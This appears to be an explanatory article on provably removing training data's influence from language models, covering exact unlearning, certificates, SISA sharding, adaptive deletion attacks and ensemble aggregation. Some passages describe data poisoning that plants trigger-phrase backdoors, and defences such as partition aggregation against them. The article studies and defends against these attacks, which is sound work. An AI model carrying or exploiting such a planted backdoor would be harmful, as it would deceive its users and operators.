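# Provably removing the influence of specific training data from language models

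## What it means to remove data from a trained model

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the effect of chosen training data from a model after training. Typically, a company has trained a language model on billions of documents, finds out that some of them should not have been included, and wants a model that those documents have not influenced. Deleting the documents from the company's disks does not change the model.

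### How a record ends up in the weights

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its output depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, most of them random at the start. Training adjusts the weights in steps. At each step, a program runs a batch of text through the model and computes the loss, which measures how little probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. The program then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and moves on to the next batch.

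Each record changes nearly every weight, and thousands of later batches change the same weights again. The program computes each update from the weights that earlier records produced, and AdamW, a common training algorithm, also rescales it according to the size of recent gradients. Removing a record from step 100 would therefore make every later update slightly different, so nobody can find and delete one example in a model's weights the way one deletes a row from a database, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024).

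Researchers can measure how much a training record changes a model's predictions. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) splits the change in loss on a text at one training step into a contribution from each record in the batch, plus terms for momentum and weight decay. A record's contribution depends on how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights, how far the record moves the weights, and how closely that movement lines up with the direction in which the loss changes fastest. The paper applies this method to Pythia, an open family of models with public training data and checkpoints (states saved during training), by simulating updates at those checkpoints.

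In the one-billion-parameter model, texts that the finished model could recite verbatim aligned more closely with their own updates than texts it could not recite. The alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited texts that occurred more than five times in the training data, about 0.25 for rarer recited texts, and roughly 0.18 for texts the model could not recite. For the frequent texts, the rest of the data pushed the model in the opposite direction from about step 256 onward, so repetition seems to have kept restoring what other records overwrote.

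Lower layers of the network carried most of the influence, and Eichin and colleagues could stop the recitation by intervening on a small set of weights. That isn't enough to count as removal, because verbatim recall is only one of the effects a record has. *Reason to Rote* (2025) finds that the parts of a model that solve clean examples appear to be among the parts that reproduce memorised noisy ones. Removing a memory can therefore damage general ability.

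### Why people want records removed

The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang used it in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, with malware detectors and recommendation engines in mind. They wanted systems to forget a piece of data together with its "lineage", meaning everything computed from it. Their motives included privacy and security. An attacker who adds doctored samples to a malware detector's training data can make it miss malware. The operator then needs to remove those samples quickly, but retraining one such detector, Zozzle, took over a day.

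"Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning" proposed rewriting the learning algorithm so that it depends on the data only through a few sums. Removing a sample then means subtracting its term from each sum and recomputing the model, which took under a second for Zozzle, a JavaScript malware detector. Language models don't fit this scheme well because they are trained in many steps, each with its own sum, computed at weights that the unwanted record has already influenced.

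*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) started from an email that the UK Biobank sent to one of the researchers. The Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million people, wrote that some participants had withdrawn and that researchers should stop using their data. In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a broad right to have companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often interpret this right as covering trained models too, though Bogen and colleagues note that this interpretation is still disputed.

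Copyright holders have their own reasons to want data removed from a model. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of certain song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on. If a model does contain a copy in the legal sense, making the model is itself an act of copying, even if a filter on the output keeps users from ever seeing the work.

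Someone who wants to remove hazardous material, such as a scientific paper on designing viruses, usually cares much more about what the model can do afterwards than about whether that particular file influenced it.

### Exact removal, certificates and similar behaviour

The full training set, D, is divided into the forget set S, which contains the records whose influence is to be removed, and the retain set D∖S, which contains everything else. The standard for removal is the retraining reference, a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Because this model never trained on the records in S, they cannot have affected its weights.

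Training starts from random weights and processes batches in random order, so running the same procedure twice gives two different models. The reference for removal is therefore a distribution of models. Ginart and colleagues defined removal as exact if the models it produces have the same distribution as models trained on D∖S. If an engineer has fixed and recorded all the random choices, exact removal can also mean producing the same model as a specified rerun.

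Retraining without the data trivially meets this definition, so the only difficulty is the amount of computation required. For k-means clustering, a simple method for grouping data points, Ginart and colleagues found exact deletion procedures that were on average more than a hundred times faster than retraining. For neural networks, the best-known exact method is SISA, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data so that only the affected models need retraining.

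Equality of distributions is a property of a procedure, so neither inspecting a single set of weights nor testing a model on a list of questions can establish it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes this point in its definition. Anyone who claims exact removal has to base the argument on how the training and the removal work.

An (ε, δ) certificate relaxes equality to closeness. Write U for the model after removal and A(D∖S) for the retraining reference. The certificate is a proof that, for every set R of possible models,

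Pr[U ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

and that the same holds with U and A(D∖S) swapped. With ε and δ both zero, the two distributions are equal and removal is exact. The form comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much any one person's data can change a published result; methods that earn such certificates usually do it by adding noise.

The inequality becomes easier to judge as a limit on membership inference, the attempt to guess from a model whether a record was in its training data. Suppose a tester receives either a model after removal or a retrained one. Let R be all the models about which the tester would answer "this one once contained the records". The probability of that answer for a retrained model is the false positive rate, and for a model after removal it is the true positive rate. Substituting gives

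true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

This bound holds for any tester with access only to the model, whatever method they use. *That which we call private* (2019) states the same bound for differential privacy. At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, the tester catches at most about 2.7% of the true cases, which is little better than guessing. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the bound is almost 30 and has no effect, since no probability exceeds 1.

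Using the swapped inequality as well tightens this slightly. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) gives the resulting formula, from which the following figures follow when δ is negligible:

| ε | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | At 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.027% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.20% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 30% |

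A certificate at ε = 8 does little to limit a tester unless the tester can tolerate almost no false alarms. The guarantee also depends on the size of the forget set. If differentially private training with δ = 0 guarantees ε for one record, the standard bound for k records is kε, so ε = 1 for one document becomes ε = 8 for eight documents.

Exact removal and certificates of this form both concern the weights, so they carry over to anything computed from the weights, including every answer the model might give. The converse fails because similar answers do not guarantee similar weights. The weakest kind of claim is that an altered model behaves like a retrained one on a set of tests. This can be good evidence, but it covers only the tests that the evaluator ran, and a different prompt or a little further training might still reveal a difference.

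### Removal is different from suppression, refusal and editing

Much of the work called unlearning for language models makes no comparison with retraining. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that the term should apply only when there is a precisely specified forget set and the aim is a model indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one retrained without that set. They sort work that doesn't meet this definition by its intent.

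Suppression lowers the probability of unwanted text, for instance by training the model to increase its loss on that text. Refusal training teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the target. Knowledge editing overwrites one association with another. Some methods scramble the model's internal activations on chosen topics, and others filter its inputs or outputs without changing the weights.

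All of these can be useful, and they may be enough for a company that only worries about what users see. Yoon and colleagues concede this but object to the evidence used to show forgetting. A common score measures how badly the model answers questions about the forget set, so a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. The retraining reference might well answer some of those questions correctly, so a model that answers fewer of them can be a worse match for it.

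The best example from Yoon and colleagues concerns a general skill rather than recited text. A developer trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions that another company's model generated, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. The developer later has to remove the solutions. Making the model fail on those particular problems is easy, but it doesn't address the data's main effect, a skill that works on new problems, which Yoon and colleagues call a derived capability. Real removal has to take the skill away if a model retrained without the solutions would lack it, even if the developer wants to keep it, and should otherwise leave it alone.

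Poisoned data works the same way. An attacker plants samples to create a hidden behaviour, such as a wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase appears, and doesn't care whether the model can quote them.

### What a retrained model can still produce

Even a perfect retraining without the requested records often leaves their content in the model, although people who ask for removal tend to expect the content to go too. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose separate words for removing the records' influence and removing the content. Untraining removes the influence of the specific records in the forget set, and is judged against a model trained on D∖S. Unlearning removes a whole concept or behaviour that those records illustrate, and is judged against a model trained without any example of it, including examples outside the forget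 set. The standard definitions of exact removal and of the (ε, δ) certificate both describe untraining.

Untraining a model on an example, which means removing that example's influence, does not always change the model's prediction for it. Suppose a model has learned from a collection with many circles and few stars, and the forget set holds two of the circles and one star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises the two deleted circles because it can learn from the many that remain, but it gets the deleted star wrong. Memorisation of an example is measured as the probability of a correct prediction on it when it is in the training data, minus that probability when it is not. If this difference is close to zero and the example has little effect on predictions for other examples, the right way to untrain it is to leave the model as it is. This follows from the definition, though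 a person who requested the deletion would find it hard to accept.

With real text, the most obvious reason that content survives deletion is that copies of it remain in the data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They collected the 50-token passages that each model could complete word for word from the first half, deleted every exact occurrence from the data, and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. The researchers checked a random sample of these and found near-duplicates of every one in the training data.

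A much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text sharing even five consecutive tokens with a target, reduced the figure to about 1%. The remaining cases were mostly predictable text, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-match version on a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, removing 1,000 memorised sequences. Again, the retrained model could complete a significant share of them.

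Near-duplicates can also be unrecognisable to a person skimming the data. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took a text the models had never seen, created up to 2,000 garbled versions by replacing every second token at random, and fine-tuned the models on them (a short extra round of training on a finished model). A model with only half a billion parameters then reproduced the original verbatim, even though a deletion tool that searches for matching passages would have found none to delete.

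Related records can have a similar effect even when they aren't copies. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) examines the reference model for TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. This model was retrained without the records to be forgotten, but a considerable portion of its answers still contained facts from them, probably because the forgotten and retained records are so similar.

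*Connecting the Dots* (2024) shows that deleting every explicit statement of a fact from the training data may not remove the fact from the model, because the model can sometimes infer it from the remaining data. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving distances between known cities and places with code names such as "City 50337". None of the statements identified the coded places, but the model could afterwards say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country and food. The ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to infer complicated patterns, and the training data was far more concentrated than scattered hints on the web would be.

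A proof of removal covers only the data in its forget set, and someone has to choose that data. Triantafillou and colleagues review experiments in which methods built for untraining fail badly when an operator has found only some of the poisoned samples. Bogen and colleagues describe the same difficulty for a copyright holder who wants Spiderman removed from an image generator. Deleting every copyrighted picture of the character would leave photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would also delete a great deal that nobody had asked to remove.

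## Exact removal by training on separate partitions

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). SISA splits the data among many separately trained models, so each record influences only one of them. When someone withdraws a record, only that model needs retraining.

### How SISA trains models and removes a record

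A company with a million records might assign each one at random to one of 20 shards, so that each shard holds about 50,000 records. It then trains a separate model on each shard. The models can share an architecture and settings, but they never exchange gradients or weights. Ordinary training on many machines also splits up the data, but the machines repeatedly merge their updates, which spreads every record's influence throughout the model.

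Within each shard, the program divides the records again into slices, for example ten slices of 5,000. It trains the model on slice 1 and saves a checkpoint, then continues on slices 1 and 2 together and saves another, and so on until the model has trained on all ten. With R slices, Bourtoule and colleagues give each stage 2/(R+1) of the usual number of passes, which keeps the total work the same as without slices.

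When a user sends a query, all 20 models make a prediction and a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, combines them.

Now someone asks the company to delete a record in slice 6 of shard 3. The company deletes the record and that shard's checkpoints from stage 6 onwards, loads the checkpoint from the end of stage 5, and reruns stages 6 to 10. The other 19 models stay as they are. If the record had been in slice 1, every checkpoint for shard 3 would have been trained on it, and the company would have to retrain that shard's model from random weights.

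### Why the result is exact

Suppose first that the assignment of records to shards and slices is fixed. The 19 other models and the checkpoint from stage 5 of shard 3 were trained without the deleted record, so training without it would produce them in the same way. From that checkpoint, the company trains on exactly the records that remain. *FedShard* (2025) gives the general rule that an operator can reuse saved training if the deleted data affected neither the records used in it nor the model it started from. Applying this rule stage by stage covers the whole ensemble.

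The assignment itself was random, and exact removal means matching a completely fresh start on the retain set, with newly drawn shards. If the program assigned each record independently, deleting one record doesn't change the odds for the others. Each is still equally likely to be in any of the 20 shards. Write z for an assignment of the remaining records and R for any set of possible ensembles. Then

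Pr[ensemble ∈ R] = Σ_z Pr[z] · Pr[ensemble ∈ R | z].

Both factors on the right are the same after a removal as after retraining from scratch, so the left side is the same too. The (ε, δ) certificate therefore holds with both ε and δ equal to zero. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, prove this by induction for any sequence of deletions and additions fixed in advance, using a variant of SISA that draws each shard independently.

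Splitting the records into shards of exactly 50,000 would weaken the argument slightly. Two deletions from the same shard would leave it with 49,998 records, and an equal split of the remaining 999,998 would never produce a shard that small. The result would then be identical to that of a specified rerun that keeps the old assignment, which is a weaker but still useful form of exactness.

The proof compares the ensemble after removal to another SISA ensemble trained without the record, not to one large model trained on all the retained data. It shows that the record's influence is gone, but not that an ensemble of 20 models is as good as the single model the company might otherwise have trained.

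### What the proof depends on

No information may pass between shards. A model trained on a twentieth of the data is usually weaker and could learn something from the others, so this rule is tempting to break. S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, retrain an affected model partly by distillation, which means training it to imitate the outputs of models whose shards did not contain the deleted records. This still removes the influence of the first person's record. But if a second person later deletes a record from one of the shards behind those outputs, the retrained model also carries that record's influence.

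S K and colleagues therefore keep a graph of which model taught which, and rerun every model that a path in the graph connects to the deleted record. In the worst case that is all of them. They call the resulting guarantee "causal exactness", meaning that the deleted records never entered the computation, even indirectly. When they use distillation, they don't claim that the result has the same distribution as retraining would give.

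The assignment of records to shards can also depend on deleted records. S K and colleagues group records using a model briefly trained on the entire dataset. Without the deleted records, that model might have grouped the remaining records differently. Under the definition of exact removal, the outdated grouping is a remaining effect of the deleted data, though S K and colleagues treat it as a loss of efficiency.

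Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, make a more careful claim of exact removal for a different kind of system, which sorts inputs into bins and stores a few sums for each bin. If they fit the bins on all inputs, they claim exact removal only of a record's label, because the bin positions still depend on the record's input. To remove the whole record exactly, they have to fit the bins on data that does not include it.

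A deleted record can also influence the models through settings such as the learning rate. If engineers chose these settings by testing values on data that included the record, then it influenced the choice and, through it, every model in the ensemble. The simplest precaution is to choose the settings using data that nobody will ask to delete. If engineers train the rule for combining the models' outputs on user data, they may have to retrain it too, which is one reason Bourtoule and colleagues preferred simple voting.

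If all 20 models start from the same pretrained base model, the proof covers only records that were added afterwards and were not also in the base model's training data.

### How much work a deletion takes

With 20 equal shards and no slicing, one request means rerunning one model, or 5% of the training. For K requests at random, a given shard escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/20)^K. The expected number of shards to rerun is therefore

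20 × (1 − 0.95^K).

Twenty requests affect about 12.8 shards on average, since some shards get several requests and others get none. The table compares handling the requests in one batch with handling each as it arrives. It leaves out the small saving from shards shrinking as records are removed.

| Random requests | Shards hit, on average | Work if handled in one batch | Work if handled one at a time |
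|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% of a full training | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% | 25% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% | 100% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% | 300% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% | 500% |

An operator who must act on each request immediately still does one twentieth of the work of one who retrains everything each time. But an operator who can wait for 100 requests might as well retrain everything once, because the chance that 100 random requests hit all 20 shards is about 89%. As *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) points out, this probability depends only on the number of shards and the number of requests, so a larger dataset doesn't reduce it.

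Slicing reduces the average work of retraining a shard by less than a third, however many slices are used. A deletion request in slice r avoids repeating the stages before r, but those stages need the least computation because they train on the fewest records. Stage i uses i/R of the shard, where R is the number of slices, so the average saving over all positions is (R−1)/(3R). With ten slices that is 30%, which reduces the work for one request from 5% of a full training run to 3.5%.

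When several requests hit the same shard, retraining must start from the earliest affected slice, which reduces the savings further. Slicing also requires more storage, because the operator keeps one checkpoint per slice for every shard. For a network of 11 million weights with ten shards and ten slices, S K and colleagues needed about 4.5 gigabytes.

Grouping the records that people are likely to delete can save much more retraining. If 20 requests all come from a group of users whose records fill two of the 20 shards, the operator reruns 10% of the training instead of 64%. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company with users in three countries. People in one country, which had a tenth of the data, were ten times as likely to request deletion as people in the largest. The program sorted records by probability of deletion and filled each shard until its expected number of requests reached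 a limit. This produced 19 unequal shards and reduced expected retraining. Accuracy on photographs of house numbers was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for random shards.

This grouping also weakens what can be proved. If the sorting program were rerun without a deleted record, that record's shard would have room for one more, and the boundaries of all the later shards could shift. The result therefore matches a rerun that keeps the old boundaries, not one that starts from scratch. Assigning each record by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other records, such as by the user's country, avoids the problem.

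Predictions about who will delete what can also be wrong, and retraining fewer shards doesn't always save much time. S K and colleagues removed all 5,000 pictures of cats from CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, and report that this affected only two or three of ten shards. The removal still took 81.2 minutes, compared with 86.7 for ordinary SISA. When they removed 500 pictures scattered across all classes, they still had to retrain eight of the ten shards despite their grouping.

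### The original experiments

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on image and tabular classifiers, using networks tiny by current standards. For the results below, they used 20 shards of 50 slices each and compared the work needed to process one batch of deletions with the work needed to retrain a single model on all the remaining data. They counted reprocessed records instead of timing the runs, after checking on three datasets that training time is proportional to that count. The column for sharding alone comes from the formula above.

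| Dataset | Records | Deletions | Speed-up from sharding alone | Speed-up with slicing | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 250,000 | 8 | 3.0× | 4.63× | under 2 points |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 604,833 | 18 | 1.7× | 2.45× | under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 1,281,167 | 39 | 1.2× | 1.36× | 19.45 points |

The ImageNet figure is for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. ImageNet has about 1,300 pictures per class, so each shard has only about 64 per class, and the individual models were poor. Averaging the models' full predictions instead of counting their votes recovered some of the lost accuracy. Even on the easy datasets, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by over five points.

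Starting from a pretrained network helped far more. Bourtoule and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and adapted it to CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. With ten shards, accuracy fell by about four percentage points when only the best guess counted, and by less than one point when any of the top five guesses could be correct. The guarantee in that experiment covers the CIFAR-100 pictures but not the ImageNet ones.

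They also tried training one model on a single shard and discarding the rest of the data. Most deletions then require no work, and handling requests one by one is expected to take one-twentieth of the computation that SISA needs. However, SISA's ensemble was more accurate, which is the main reason for training the other 19 models.

Bourtoule and colleagues argue that SISA saves work in practice because deletion requests are rare. They cite a study of search-engine removals in which requests amounted to roughly one in a million records. But in all three rows of the table, about 0.003% of the dataset is deleted, and the speed-up still falls from 4.63 to 1.36 as the dataset grows. The speed-up depends on the number of requests per shard, and it largely disappears at about three. At one request per million records, a dataset of a billion records would receive a thousand requests, which would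 almost certainly affect all 20 shards. A dataset of that size could be split into many more shards, but only if models trained on such small fractions of it were still good enough to use.

### When people choose deletions after seeing the model

The proof assumes that deletion requests are independent of how the program divided the data into shards. This is reasonable if people request deletion for reasons unrelated to the model. But a person may well request deletion because of something they learned from a published model, whose behaviour depends on the shards. Gupta and colleagues call such requests adaptive and show that they can break the guarantee completely.

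Their counterexample splits a dataset with exactly two copies of every record into three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that gives the correct label for a record in its shard and a blank for anything else. The ensemble takes a majority vote. If the two copies of a record are in different shards, two of the three models give the correct label and the ensemble is right. If both copies are in the same shard, two models give a blank and the ensemble is wrong. Two copies land in different shards with probability 2/3, so the ensemble gets about two thirds of the records right.

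Now the owners of all the correctly classified records delete them, and SISA removes each one as prescribed. Only the pairs that happened to share a shard remain, so the ensemble gets every remaining record wrong. Retraining from scratch would draw new shards and get about two thirds of them right. With 30 pairs initially, about ten remain, and the chance that a fresh draw puts both copies together in all ten is 1 in 3^10, or 1 in 59,049. More pairs make this chance arbitrarily small, so no value of ε, however large, gives a certificate that covers this case with δ below 1/4.

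No deleted record has contributed to any of the remaining models. Given the old assignment, the ensemble is still identical to one retrained without the deleted records, so the weaker form of exactness still holds. However, the old assignment is no longer a typical random one, because the choice of deletions depended on it.

Gupta and colleagues also tested real neural networks in a setting where each shard's model is public. Networks tend to be overconfident about their own training data, so the researchers guessed that each picture belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about its correct label. They then deleted the pictures they had assigned to half the shards and checked whether those shards' models had become less accurate than the others. If everything had been retrained from scratch, this would happen half the time. On CIFAR-10 with six shards, it happened in roughly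 92% of 300 trials, even though only 30% of the guesses about individual pictures were right, compared with 17% expected by chance.

Their repair hides the random choices made in training from the people who make deletion requests. The operator samples each of k shards independently, including each record with probability 1/k, so a record may be in no shard, one or several. The operator also keeps the models secret and adds randomness to the vote so that the published answers are differentially private with respect to the random choices rather than the records. People base their requests on these answers, so the requests can also reveal little about the choices, and the original proof still holds approximately.

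If all the answers together are (ε, δ)-private in this sense, the probability of any outcome is at most e^α times its probability under retraining, plus a small term, where α is of order ε²k + k√(δ/ε). This bound can fail with a small probability. The guarantee is therefore no longer exact and covers only one direction of the comparison.

It also limits how many answers the operator can publish, because each one uses up some of the privacy. If each answer is ε₀-private, the operator can publish about ε²/(8 ε₀² ln(1/δ)) of them before retraining everything with new shards. For ε = 0.5, ε₀ = 0.01 and δ of one in a million, that is 22 answers. With 20 shards and a standard private vote at this ε₀, even a label that all 20 models agree on would have odds of only 1.1 to 1 over any one other label. Gupta and colleagues concede that the constants in their theorems are too large for most realistic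 uses.

Much less noise was enough to stop their own attack. When they added noise to the gradients during training, the attack's results on CIFAR-10 with six shards were statistically indistinguishable from chance, and accuracy after the deletions was 45.5% instead of 50.7%. This is encouraging, but a better attack might still succeed.

Their observation that adaptive requests don't cause this problem for deterministic methods leads to another solution. If the company assigns each record by a fixed rule and saves every random seed, the ensemble after a removal is identical to the one a specified rerun would produce, regardless of who requested the deletion or why.

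Even a perfect rerun of training without a deleted record can reveal something about that record. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) shows this with a "model" that is just the sum of the numbers in a dataset. It compares two datasets, (−2, −1, 2) and (−2, 1, 2), whose published sums are −1 and 1. Suppose that everyone with a negative number leaves if the sum is negative, and that everyone with a positive number leaves otherwise. The sum of what remains is 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. Somebody who sees only this later sum, and knows how people react, can tell whether the deleted record was −1 or 1, because that record influenced which other people left.

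Chourasia and Shah conclude that protecting deleted records from adaptive requests also requires differential privacy for the records that stay. The remaining records need protection for another reason too. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes attacks in which someone learns about other people's records by deleting their own. Definitions that assume requests are independent of the model are still popular, according to *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026).

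## Combining the outputs of separately trained models

A SISA ensemble of classifiers can answer a query with a single vote, but a language model generates hundreds of tokens, each depending on the ones before it. The operator therefore needs a rule for combining the models' outputs at each token. This rule also determines how much one model, and therefore one record, can affect the text before anyone asks for a deletion.

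### Choosing each token

Each model in the ensemble receives the same text and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in a shared vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Under voting, each model votes for its most probable token, and the token with the most votes wins. Averaging probabilities takes the mean of the models' probabilities for each token and samples from the result. Averaging logits takes the mean of the logits before exponentiating, which is equivalent to multiplying the n models' probabilities for each token, taking the nth root and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With any of these methods, the program adds the chosen token to the text, and all the models continue from the extended text.

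Suppose 20 members choose between tokens A and B, and A continues a private record that only one member trained on. That member gives A a probability of 99%, and the other 19 give it 0.1%. Voting selects B by 19 to 1. Averaging probabilities gives A about 5%, and averaging logits gives it 0.18%.

To delete a record from an ensemble of 20 models, each trained on its own shard, the operator only needs to retrain the model whose shard contains the record, as in SISA. This is enough provided that engineers did not fit the rule for combining outputs (for example, extra weight for some models) to data that included the record. The operator can also drop the affected model immediately and add the retrained one later. Until then, the ensemble matches one trained on the other 19 shards, so removing one record temporarily removes a twentieth of the data.

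### How far one member can move the text

Averaging probabilities gives a guarantee even before a deletion. Write pᵢ for member i's next-token distribution, p for the average over all n members, and p₋ᵢ for the average without member i. Then

p = ((n − 1)/n) · p₋ᵢ + (1/n) · pᵢ, so p − p₋ᵢ = (1/n) · (pᵢ − p₋ᵢ).

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It never exceeds 1, so dropping member i changes the next-token distribution by at most 1/n. The same bound applies to replacing the member with a retrained one.

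A longer text can be generated with and without member i, using random numbers that make the two versions agree as often as possible. While the texts are still the same, the next tokens differ with probability at most 1/n, so the chance that the texts differ anywhere in L tokens is at most L/n. With 20 members, this bound reaches 1 at 20 tokens and gives no information about longer texts. The slightly tighter bound 1 − (1 − 1/n)^L doesn't help, since at 500 tokens it differs from 1 by less than one part in a hundred billion. Keeping L/n to 5% for 500 tokens would take 10,000 members.

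An operator could remove the dependence on length by picking one member at random to write the whole reply. The average is then over complete texts, and the limit on total variation distance is 1/n for a reply of any length. But with 20 members, one reply in 20 would come entirely from the member that trained on the private record, so a small total variation distance can still allow a rare but complete leak. Every reply would also be only as good as a single member's.

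Logit averaging has no comparable limit, although it did best in the example above. A logit can be any number, so one member can outweigh all the others. In the example, A becomes the more likely token if the odd member's logit for A exceeds its logit for B by 132, which gives B a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁷ in that member. A well-behaved model is unlikely to assign a probability that low, but a proof has to cover the models that training could produce, and a large enough logit can bring a token's combined probability arbitrarily close to 1.

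Clipping every logit to between −c and c restores a bound on each member's influence. Dropping one of n members then shifts each average logit by at most 2c/n, which changes any token's probability by a factor of at most e^(4c/n). With 20 members and c = 10, the bound is a factor of 7.4 for a single token, and these factors multiply over the length of the text.

### Votes with a safe margin

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses voting to defend classifiers against poisoned training data. The method works like SISA without slices, except that it assigns each record to a partition using a hash function, a fixed calculation on that record. Changing one record therefore can't move any other to a different partition. Training uses sorted data and a fixed random seed.

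Adding or deleting one record changes one partition, so it changes at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and reduces the lead by two. After k additions or deletions, the lead has shrunk by at most 2k, so the winner stays the same if its original lead was more than 2k. It also stays the same with a lead of exactly 2k if the tie-breaking rule favours it. Editing a record counts as two changes, because the edited version may be assigned to a different partition.

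If 20 models, each trained on a separate partition of the data, vote 15 to 5 for an answer, no four deletions can change it. Any number of deletions from a single partition affects only one vote. A company can therefore show that an answer would have been the same without a record, even though one of the voting models was trained on it.

This argument extends to generated text, unlike the bound for averaging. Suppose the ensemble always outputs the token with the most votes, and the lead exceeds 2k at every position. Removing k records leaves the first token unchanged, so all unaffected members receive the same text when they vote on the second, and the same reasoning applies to every later token. At most k members are affected, and they are the same ones at every position, so the guarantee doesn't weaken with length. However, it no longer holds if the lead is 2k or less at even one position,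 and free-flowing text has many positions where several words are plausible.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions of training examples. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, the figure was nine. Withstanding 500 changes requires a lead of about 1,000 votes, and so at least that many separately trained models. That is feasible for small digit classifiers but hard to imagine for large language models. With 20 models, even a unanimous vote is safe against only nine changes in different partitions, or ten if a tie is resolved in favor of the original answer.

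According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, partitioning the training data and using the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness against poisoning. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the same guarantee covers backdoors, as long as the attacker can't trigger the behaviour without having poisoned the training data.

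### Private prediction

Private prediction applies differential privacy to a model's answers instead of its weights. It suits a company that lets users send queries but never releases the model. When each model is trained on a separate shard of the data, only one model is trained on a given record, and adding a little randomness when combining the models' outputs can hide that model's contribution.

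PATE, a method from 2016, adds random noise to the vote counts and returns the label with the highest noisy count. This works well for a few classifications but badly for long texts. If one member changes its vote, two counts change by one each, so hiding the change with a privacy loss of ε₀ requires noise that is typically about 2/ε₀ votes. If the losses for 500 tokens are simply added, keeping the total at ε = 1 requires an ε₀ of 0.002 and noise of about 1,000 votes, while an ensemble of 20 models casts only 20 votes per token. More careful accounting reduces the noise to a little over 200 votes if δ is 10⁻⁵, which is still far too much for 20 votes.

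Later versions of PATE count less privacy loss for queries on which the ensemble members clearly agree. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, object that the privacy loss then depends on the private data, so even checking whether the privacy budget has run out reveals something about that data.

Language models normally sample their output, which provides a source of randomness that classifiers lack. *Submix* (2022), by Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues, uses this randomness. The method splits each part of a private dataset in half and fine-tunes a copy of a public model on each half. If the two copies predict similar next tokens, neither is likely to be relying on something unique to its half, and SubMix uses their predictions almost unchanged. If they disagree, it mixes in more of the public model's predictions.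 When predicting 1,024 tokens with GPT-2, SubMix kept nearly 75% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, with ε as low as 2.

SubMix stops using the private models when its budget runs out, and sensitive queries use up the budget faster, so its stopping time leaks a little information. The paper accounts for this with a relaxed definition called operational privacy, and argues that the leak is small and has a provable limit.

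Flemings and colleagues avoid the relaxed definition by fixing the number of tokens in advance. Their method, PMixED, mixes each member's distribution with the public model's so that the mixture is within a set distance of the public distribution, then averages the mixtures and samples a token. The proof starts from the same decomposition of p as above. In a plain average, a token to which only member i assigns nonzero probability has positive probability with that member and zero without it, so no finite ε bounds the ratio. PMixED bounds the ratio by keeping every mixture close to the same public distribution.

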